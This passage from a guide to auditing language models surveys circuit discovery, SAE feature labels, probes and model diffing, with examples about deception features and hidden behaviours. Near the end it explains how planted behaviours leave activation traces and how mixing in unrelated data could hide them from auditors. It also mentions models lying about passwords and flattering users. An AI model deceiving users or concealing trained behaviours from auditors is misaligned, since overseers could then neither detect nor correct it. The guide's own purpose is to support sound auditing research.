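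Part of the component result follows from how few components there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234, so the top 10% is 24 components. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG put 20 to 24 of them in the top 10%, depending on the task. A list of nearly every MLP block will recur on almost any input, and removing those blocks will damage almost any task. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads make up more than half of each circuit.

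The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which each have a gap of about 13 points. RelP's component circuits also did little more damage than random components, so an auditor would have only weak evidence that they cause the behaviour.

### Exceptions and shared machinery

Three tasks depart from the general pattern. In the logic task, ablation did little damage at either level. Gemma 2 2B answered only 51% of these two-choice questions correctly, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

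In the indirect-object task, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged, and a further test in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani removed the 256 SAE features that recurred across the sentences, and the model still got every answer right. When they instead removed each sentence's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which means the name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from sentence to sentence. An auditor who kept only recurring units would have discarded the features that determine the answer.

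Li and Subramani compared pairs of component circuits and removed only the components found in one circuit and not the other. For most tasks, removing these exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to. Addition was an exception. Removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. A component-level explanation can therefore be specific, but the auditor has to test each one.

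One might hope that SAE features would be both consistent and specific. In Gemma 2 2B, the only one of the five models for which Li and Subramani tested features, they behaved much like neurons:

| Unit | Average reuse | Specificity gap (% of intact accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91% or more on every task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3 |

Most of the features' advantage in reuse comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of neuron circuits. However, they started out smaller because the researchers took the top 10% of all neurons, but the top 10% of only those features that differed between the two prompts.

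To see what the tasks have in common, Li and Subramani looked for components that were in all six EAP-IG circuits of Llama 3.2 3B. They found 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head gives the marker at the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as it gives the whole body of the prompt. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in the indirect-object task. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These components look general-purpose, though the researchers did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do.

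Even a small group of neurons can turn out to have a general role. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same 12 neurons also affected its answers to ten new questions. But replacing their activations with those from a question about another country changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model's answers depend on these neurons staying near their usual activations, but there is no evidence that the neurons carry information about any particular capital. An auditor who used only zero ablation and a random control could easily have reported that they store the answer.

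### When two methods name different parts

In Li and Subramani's measurements, the choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If every circuit had 70 components, these averages would correspond to about 26 and 50 shared components.

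EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and more components from early layers than RelP does. Li and Subramani computed RelP's coefficients on the counterpart prompt, whereas EAP-IG averaged gradients between the two prompts, so some of the disagreement may come from this choice rather than from the methods themselves.

Suppose one auditor uses EAP-IG and attributes refusal mainly to MLP blocks, while another uses RelP and attributes it mainly to attention heads. Their disagreement doesn't show that either made a mistake, or that the model has two refusal mechanisms. Agreement between two auditors who both used EAP-IG wouldn't mean much either, since the method also returns similar lists of components for unrelated tasks. It would be better to ablate both circuits in the same way on the same new prompts, with random controls, and then repeat the comparison on tasks unrelated to refusal.

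Smaller choices can matter as much as the choice of method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines the circuits that EAP-IG finds in a Llama chat model for choosing a later year. Taking the median of scores across examples instead of the sum, and changing the replacement value, reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086.

Changing the prompts has a similar effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG selects different connections when given new samples from the same set of prompts, and that different sentence templates need separate circuits. It proposes a scoring method whose selections are at least as stable as EAP-IG's. Seth and colleagues found that circuits from EAP-IG and related methods were highly stable across samples. However, their toolkit reports scores for components or neurons, which may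 vary less than connections.

If a circuit still works on new prompts, it may not matter that those prompts yield a different list of components. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this with 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In some other pairs, only one of the two circuits did, perhaps because one variant needs everything the other needs and more. An auditor who finds a refusal circuit on direct requests therefore shouldn't assume that it explains refusals of requests framed as fiction.

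### Two circuits for one function

Even with the method and prompts fixed, more than one explanation may pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "identifiability" from statistics for this problem. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards for acceptance.

Take a small network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It has four neurons:

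n₁ = ReLU(a − b)

n₂ = ReLU(b − a)

n₃ = ReLU(a + b)

n₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = 0.5n₁ + 0.5n₂ + 0.5n₃ − n₄

The network answers "yes" if its output is above 0.25. The table shows the output of the whole network and of each half when the other half is set to zero.

| a, b | n₁ and n₂ only | n₃ and n₄ only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
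| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first circuit checks whether one input is larger than the other. The second checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. They share no neurons, yet each gives the right answer every time. An auditor looking for a small circuit that reproduces the answers would report whichever one the search found first.

The meaning of a single neuron can also be ambiguous. The activation of n₃ is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are 1. The neuron represents "a or b" if an auditor counts both 1 and 2 as "on", but "a and b" if only 2 counts. The second reading fails here because n₄ already represents "a and b", and the answer can't be computed from "a and b" alone. But this kind of check may fail to rule out many readings.

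Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the same function and tried every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave perfect answers, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They repeated this with many small networks, and none had just one interpretation. The number of interpretations grew with the size of the network but fell when they trained a network on several functions at once, up to about four. These are toy networks, and the count treats circuits that differ by one connection as distinct. The researchers accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

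In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Twenty searches without the penalty, each from a different random starting point, produced circuits that were nearly always right but had only 20 connections in common.

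Chen and colleagues argue that the model supports the task in many ways at once during normal operation, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, although over 90% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit therefore seems to work only if it keeps the few connections it shares with the first, or only if the rest of the model is disabled. In the latter case, it shows what the model's parts can do in isolation rather than what they do in the intact model.

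Their smallest circuit raises the same doubt. It has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, and it picks the right name in 86.7% of sentences. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the score of the name it attends to. The circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit relies on a shortcut and is a poor guide to how the intact model finds the name.

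Yavuz found alternatives with a milder intervention. The model had to answer questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question about the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer that step's answer ("Simba") to the right one ("Scar"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Some cases had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each switch the preference: 3 of 10 in Qwen3 1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B. Alternatives were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the data.

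### How much does uniqueness matter?

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues call this the pragmatic stance, which requires only that an explanation help people predict or control the model. An auditor who wants to disable a behaviour may not care which of two circuits is "the" mechanism, as long as the intervention works.

Having more than one explanation matters more when an auditor wants to predict behaviour. In the four-neuron network, when a is 2 and b is 0, a case outside the original tests, the first circuit alone gives 1, which means "yes", while the second gives 0, which means "no". Two explanations that fit every tested prompt can therefore lead an auditor to expect opposite behaviour on a new one. Testing the network on such a case is also a good way to choose between them.

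Stricter tests can settle some conflicts. In the example, each circuit produces only half of the network's output, and removing either one leaves every answer right. An auditor who measured the size of the output as well as the answer, and tested whether each circuit was necessary, would conclude that the network uses both methods. Méloux and colleagues suggest similar criteria, which require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well. They don't expect a preference for the smallest circuit to solve the problem, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

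Different lists of components may also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small open models in the Pythia family, all for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

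Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found different circuits with different functions. So the researchers recommend testing each circuit under every condition before claiming that two lists of components describe two mechanisms. Chen and colleagues found almost no common core on a different task with a different search method, so an auditor can't assume that one exists.

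Low specificity could also reflect a real feature of the model. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and use them in many tasks. Earlier researchers reported that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also serve a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a common method. Li and Subramani object that two tasks may share a component because every task needs it. To distinguish a common method from components that every task needs, the auditor has to include unrelated tasks in the comparison.

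Finally, making claims narrower can remove a conflict between them. "These MLP blocks are needed for refusal" and "these neurons are needed for refusing requests about weapons" can both be true, because the first is about whole blocks and the second is about neurons on a smaller set of inputs. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues could not find an accurate circuit for the whole indirect-object task without the three connections of their smallest circuit. They could find accurate circuits without those connections when they treated the two orders in which the names can appear as separate tasks. The three connections are therefore indispensable only under a particular definition of the task. But stating the units and inputs doesn't help when two circuits made of the same kind of unit pass the same tests on the same inputs, as in the four-neuron network.

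### What the auditor can do

The auditor should first ablate the circuit on other tasks, including some unrelated to the behaviour. In the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, a high score on a related task means that the circuit carries over to that task, but a specific circuit should score low on unrelated tasks. The auditor should also replace the units' activations with those from other prompts of the same kind, as Yavuz did, to see whether the units carry information specific to the input.

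The auditor should then repeat the search with new samples of prompts, different wording and at least two scoring methods. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select. But important units can change from input to input, as the indirect-object features show, so the auditor should report the remaining connections separately instead of dropping them.

Suppose an auditor runs ten searches for a refusal circuit, five with each of two methods, and then removes three of the candidates one at a time:

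| Unit | Searches that found it | Drop in refusals (points) | Drop in arithmetic accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 3 | 10 of 10 | 70 | 68 |
| Head in layer 14 | 9 of 10 | 25 | 1 |
| Neuron in layer 20 | 2 of 10 | 4 | 0 |

The MLP block has the largest effect and appears in every search, but the model also needs it for arithmetic. The head is the most likely of the three to be specific to refusal, although the auditor would have to test it on more tasks than arithmetic to confirm this. The neuron may be noise, or it may have a large effect on a few prompts. The auditor can check this by measuring its effect on each prompt separately. A report that called all three "the refusal circuit" would hide these differences.

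## How can an auditor tell what a component represents?

Suppose ablation tests show that a feature affects a model's lies and little else. An auditor who calls it "the deception feature" is claiming both that the feature matters for deceptive replies and that it represents deception. The tests support only the first claim. To support the second, the auditor needs separate evidence about what information the feature carries.

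### A unit can matter without matching its name

Suppose a chat model's instructions contain a password and tell the model to deny having one. One feature is active whenever a text mentions passwords. When the auditor removes it, the model can no longer tell what the user is asking about and stops making the denial, so the feature matters for this lie. But the feature is just as active when a user asks how to reset a password, and it is inactive when the model lies about a shop's opening hours. It therefore represents passwords rather than deception, and using it as a deception detector would miss most lies and flag many honest replies.

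Researchers sometimes name features based only on how changing them affects the model's replies. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as non-deceptive if the model reveals a secret key. The researchers added or subtracted five times a feature's activation, and stored 112 features as "deception features" because this switched the model between revealing and withholding the key. Some may represent deception, but a feature for keys or refusals could also pass this test, as could any feature if the change is large enough to disrupt the reply.

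A label can also suggest an effect that the unit doesn't have. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) searched public SAE features for labels such as "deception" and "dishonesty", then turned those features up and down while a model played a game that rewarded lying. It found only three cases in which this affected lying. In one, suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented lying but badly damaged the model's coherence. In another, turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model write guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

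### Where labels come from

Researchers usually start by looking for a common theme in the passages on which a unit is most active. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) labels features this way and describes the labels as aids to the reader rather than definitive names. The method works best when a unit responds to single words. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text is needed to activate a direction, and found that directions in deeper layers tend to need more. A reader who sees only the word on which such a direction is most active may therefore miss what it responds to.

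For an attention head, researchers also look at which earlier positions it attends to. If a head always attends to the word that followed the last occurrence of the current word, "induction head" is a natural label. But attention doesn't show what a head copies from those positions, so Wang and colleagues also passed names through the output weights of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels. (Other tools put a whole activation into words instead of labelling single units.) Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a common procedure:

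1. Collect up to 15 of the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they share.
3. Give a second model the description and 100 test passages. The feature is active on 50 of these, at various strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which are random.
4. Ask the second model to predict from the description alone whether the feature is active on each passage.

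The label's score is the share of correct predictions. Guessing gives 0.5.

### Scoring a label

Suppose a feature has the label "deception", and an auditor checks it on 10,000 passages, 100 of which are about deception.

| Feature's activation | Passages | About deception | About something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Weak | 180 | 40 | 140 |
| Zero | 9,800 | 40 | 9,760 |

The 140 passages that activate the feature without being about deception are false positives. They might describe magic tricks or surprise parties. The 40 passages about deception that leave it inactive are false negatives. Two measures summarise these errors:

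precision = 60 / 200 = 30% (the share of active cases that fit the label)

recall = 60 / 100 = 60% (the share of fitting cases in which the feature is active)

All the false positives are weak examples, so an auditor who reads only the strong examples at the top of the list would see no false positives and measure a precision of 100%.

The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives) = 120 / 300 = 0.40

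In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a version of F1 that corrects for how rare each concept is. Their reference labels are the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Users often leave out side topics, so a feature for Europe may be counted as wrong when it activates on a post that does mention Europe. An auditor should read some of the false positives before concluding that the feature is at fault.

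The automated test is much better at detecting that a feature activates on unrelated passages than that it stays inactive on passages that fit its description. Of 50 passages that activate the feature in the example, about 15 would be about deception, so the second model would get 15 right and 35 wrong. It would get nearly all of the inactive passages right, for a score of about 0.65. If the feature were inactive on all 140 of the unrelated passages, the score would rise to nearly 1, although the feature would still be inactive on 40% of the passages about deception. Those missed passages make up only 0.4% of the inactive ones, so a random sample of 50 inactive passages will usually contain none.

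Labels can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the automated label for one feature was "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature picks out Italian topics with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Splitting and absorption

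SAE training can produce the false negatives that the automated test misses. Suppose a model represents "city" and "Paris" as two directions of length 1, at right angles, and its activation on the word "Paris" is the sum of the two. An SAE with one feature for each direction uses both, each with an activation of 1. If its Paris feature points along the sum instead, the SAE uses only that feature, with an activation of 1.41, and the city feature is inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, and the code is sparser whether training penalises the number of active features or their total activation (1.41 instead of 2).

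Training favours absorption, in which a "city" feature stays inactive on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature carries the information that Paris is a city. The "city" feature's label would still look correct, because its strongest examples would all be cities. But if an auditor removed that feature to test whether the model relies on the information that Paris is a city, the Paris feature would still supply it, and the test would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need it.

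Larger SAEs have more room to split a general feature into narrower ones. An auditor who monitors a single feature labelled "deception" may then miss lies that activate narrower features instead.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with a similar gap. Its label mentions living rooms, and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was inactive on the French phrase itself. Among 16 languages, it was most active on English. A test on new English text would not have revealed this gap.

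### Would random features score as well?

A high label score is informative only if features that have learned little score lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. They made three versions:

- Frozen decoder: each feature's direction stays random.
- Frozen encoder: the random starting weights largely determine which text activates each feature, and training adjusts only its threshold and direction.
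- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.

The tests mainly used one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features per SAE. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated labels, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact about a subject without changing others. Some features of the partly random SAEs even had abstract labels, such as words for kindness.

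However, the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a concept unrelated to it. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7. With a frozen decoder, the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. The frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE at detecting concepts with a single feature, scoring 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

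Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. If this carries over to language models, SAEs are least reliable for the rare features that an auditor of hidden behaviour may care about most. However, the directions in this test were active independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues present all these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

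*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies the same idea to the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs got similar label scores whether the transformer they were trained on had random or trained weights. A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text, so a feature can follow a pattern in the text that no later part of the model uses. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays a reply from other researchers, who accept the result but attribute part of it to the labelling procedure.

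An auditor can also retrain the SAE from a different random starting point and check whether the same features reappear. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs that differ only in that starting point. With limited training, their reconstructions could appear to have converged even though their directions matched each other hardly better than random directions would. If a feature disappears when the SAE is retrained, its label may describe the SAE more than the model.

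### Comparisons with probes and prompts

If SAE features capture a model's own concepts, they should help auditors detect those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the best of five standard classifiers on validation data, then repeated the choice with classifiers trained on SAE features added to the options. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE classifier in 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers gave no improvement on average when training examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some training labels were wrong. SAE classifiers often did worse than a simple probe when the test text differed in kind from the training text.

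Earlier researchers, who combined activations from every token, had reported a small advantage for SAE features on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues at first used only the last token. When they also combined tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE features outperformed probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they gave the probes a good way to combine tokens too. SAE features did have some successes, such as a single feature for ungrammatical sentences that was better than an ordinary probe at judging sentences a well-known grammar dataset had mislabelled.

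Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested labels more directly. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. Some test texts were misleading because they used a related word in another sense. For the concept "river bank", such a text might mention a bank that lends money. The researchers also tried to steer the models to include each concept in their replies. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the user's instruction. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

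| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces compute by training only a small set of added weights. Counting words detects the concepts well, so the synthetic texts must differ a lot in vocabulary, and the test may be easier than detecting concepts in ordinary text.

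The two SAE rows are the most useful for judging labels. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using 144 labelled texts instead of the public label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A suitable feature often existed, but the public label was on a different one. They partly blame automated labelling, which tends to describe single words and miss abstract concepts. Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, though, so how well a feature detects a concept is separate from how well it makes the model produce that concept.

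Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAEs steer much better with better labels. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to Stack Exchange tags and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features did about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with their labels. But when they rated only whether the concept appeared in the model's reply, features nearly matched prompting. The results also held up fairly well when they chose features only by their match with the tags, without first checking each feature's effect. This is good evidence that a carefully tested label can predict what a feature does for the best matches, but weak evidence about the thousands of features they left out.

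More recent evidence on deception is also mixed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares ordinary activations with SAE features at one layer of Gemma 2 27B and finds no clear overall gain from the features, although they improved some probes on one type of lie.

These comparisons favour probes when the auditor already knows the concept and has labelled examples. An auditor can't use a probe to find a concept that nobody thought to label, so SAEs may still be useful for generating hypotheses. After finding a concept with an SAE, the auditor can collect examples of it and check whether a probe or a prompt detects it better.

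### An applied test: detecting insider threats

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) tests explanations that could affect people's jobs. An insider threat is a worker who misuses legitimate access, for instance by copying confidential files before leaving. The main detector is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, fine-tuned on written records of ordinary working days. It gives a high score to any day whose record it predicts poorly. The records come from a simulated organisation with scripted incidents.

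To explain the scores, Angdembay trained an SAE on the differences that fine-tuning had made to the model's activations. The explanation is the five features that were most elevated on some insiders' incident days, compared with their activity among workers with no incidents. An analyst could easily take these for features of "insider behaviour". Angdembay asked whether the features are associated with incidents, whether the model depends on them, and whether that dependence is specific to incidents and survives changes to the test.

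The association was weak. In a small dataset with five insiders, the features were active on only 14 of the 73 incident days not used to choose them, and all 14 belonged to two people. Many of the chosen features also changed when the insiders were compared with a different group of workers. The score partly reflected who a worker was, since the records include fields such as role and personality. When Angdembay scored only the recorded activity, the AUC for separating insiders' incident days from their own normal days rose from 0.684 to 0.851.

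The model depended on the five features. Removing them raised its prediction error on incident days by 4.41 thousandths of a nat per token, making the average token about 0.4% less likely. Removing five other commonly active features had almost no effect. But relative to this control, removing the five features raised the error by 4.60 thousandths of a nat more on matched normal days than on incident days. The features matter for predicting workers' activity in general, so the evidence doesn't support calling them "insider" features.

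In another test, Angdembay replaced the features' values on an insider's day with values from other workers' days. If the features represented misuse, values from innocent workers should have made the insider's day easier to predict than values from other insiders' incidents did. They made it harder to predict than those values did, even after Angdembay subtracted the same difference for the control features.

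Angdembay then examined how much such results depend on the choice of control. A good control changes the activation about as much as the removal does but leaves the five features' readings intact. To find the closest such edit, the auditor has to decide how much a change in each coordinate of the activation counts. One standard rule counts all coordinates equally, and another counts each relative to its typical size. The tipping radius estimates how far the rule must move before the effect disappears:

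tipping radius = 2 × |effect| / (sum of the absolute sensitivities)

Here the effect is how much more error the removal causes than the control does. A sensitivity is the rate at which this effect changes with the logarithm of one coordinate's weight. If the effect is 4 and the sensitivities are 3, −4 and 1, the radius is (2 × 4) / (3 + 4 + 1) = 1. Shifting each log-weight by half the radius, in the direction that reduces the effect, lowers the effect by 0.5 × 8 = 4, to zero.

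In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, the radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard rules. Moving the rule that far in the worst direction removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size changed the effect by at most 11%, except in five runs with small or uncertain effects. An ordinary robustness check would therefore have missed the weakness.

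An auditor who fixes the rule in advance is unlikely to choose the worst direction by accident, because finding it requires knowing the result. The danger is that someone adjusts the rule after seeing the result. Most of the runs also used general-purpose models on logs or web text, to check whether the result holds for other models and data. In the fine-tuned detectors, the effects were often too small to measure. Angdembay did not test whether analysts make better decisions with these explanations.

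### What would support a label?

A useful test gives different results under the proposed label and under its most plausible rival. For the password example, the auditor could run four:

| Test | If the feature represents deception | If it represents passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Read new examples of lies on other topics | Active | Inactive |
| Read honest replies about passwords | Inactive | Active |
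| Remove it while the model lies about opening hours | Fewer lies | No change |
| Remove it while the model explains how to reset a password | No change | Worse explanation |

The new examples should differ from those used to write the label in topic, style and language, or the test will miss gaps like the one in the "living room" feature. They should also include some that activate the component only weakly. To find false negatives, the auditor has to collect cases of the concept independently instead of sampling text at random. Stories about liars and replies in which the model itself lies need separate tests, because a feature that detects deception as a topic may be inactive when the model deceives someone.

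The misleading examples should share words with the concept but not its meaning, as in AxBench. For "deception", these could include "lie down" and "a trick of the light". If the feature activates on them, it may be responding to vocabulary.

An auditor can test a feature's label by changing the feature and checking whether the label correctly predicts what changes and what stays the same. The auditor should keep the change within the feature's normal range and run the same tests on random features. If changing a feature labelled as lying affects everything else as much as it affects lies, that would be a reason to reject the label, as with the insider-threat features.

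If the label fails some of the tests, the auditor can narrow it to what the evidence supports, such as "active on English mentions of passwords". If no short description predicts the feature well, the auditor can leave the feature unnamed and report its number and the measured effect of removing it.

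## How can components be tied to what training added?

Testing a label properly takes several experiments, too many to run for every feature of an SAE. An auditor can shorten the list of candidates by comparing the model with an earlier version. Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on much less text, and many publish the weights of both. If the chat model misleads users, the auditor can start with whatever differs between the two.

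Model diffing compares models to find what changed between them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) liken it to programmers reviewing only the lines that changed since the last version of a program. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that such a comparison could have flagged the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users too much.

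### Activation differences on the same text

The simplest internal comparison runs both models on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

difference = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the base model

Much of the difference on any one text depends on that text, so the auditor averages over many. Here is an example with activations of two numbers:

| Text begins | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference |
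|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather" | (2.0, 0.1) | (2.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.8) |
| "In 1987" | (−1.0, 0.3) | (−1.2, 1.0) | (−0.2, 0.7) |
| "Click here" | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.6, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Average | | | (0.0, 0.8) |

The changes in the first number cancel out, while the second number is higher on every text. Fine-tuning has added a constant push in the second number's direction, whatever the text.

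In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues looked for such a push in 33 test models, each trained to have a known behaviour. Twenty were trained to treat false facts as true, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six were trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one favoured cats after training on lists of numbers. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

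For each fine-tuned model, the researchers averaged the difference between its middle-layer activations and the base model's over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. When they inserted this average into a prompt that makes the model name the token a vector most resembles, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also used the average to steer the model on ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice replied with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

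To measure how useful these clues are, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. A second language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right objective and 4 or 5 required specific details.

| GPT-5's evidence | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
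|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The advantage varied by behaviour. Prompts alone worked very well on the guessing-game models, because their outputs readily show that they are playing a game.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The researchers see their success as a reason for caution, because they suspect that the constant push is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by always favouring baking, even when nothing in the text suggests it.

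They tested this by setting the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference to the base model's value. This made the fine-tuning documents harder to predict in all three models they tried. In two of them, it also made ordinary web text easier to predict, as one would expect if the push is useful only for the fine-tuning documents. As a control, they made the same replacement along the difference between the activations at two random positions in chat text, which usually had little effect. In the third model, a small Gemma, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that even the control did harm, so the result on web text is hard to interpret.

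Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false fact weakened them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the objective. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no readable trace. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore doubt that test models with one narrow behaviour are realistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour during broad training. They advise anyone who builds test models to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. The 91% result applies to narrow training, so finding no trace in a commercial chat model would be weak evidence that it has no hidden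 behaviour. A developer could also hide a behaviour by deliberately mixing in unrelated data.

### A few features behind a broad change

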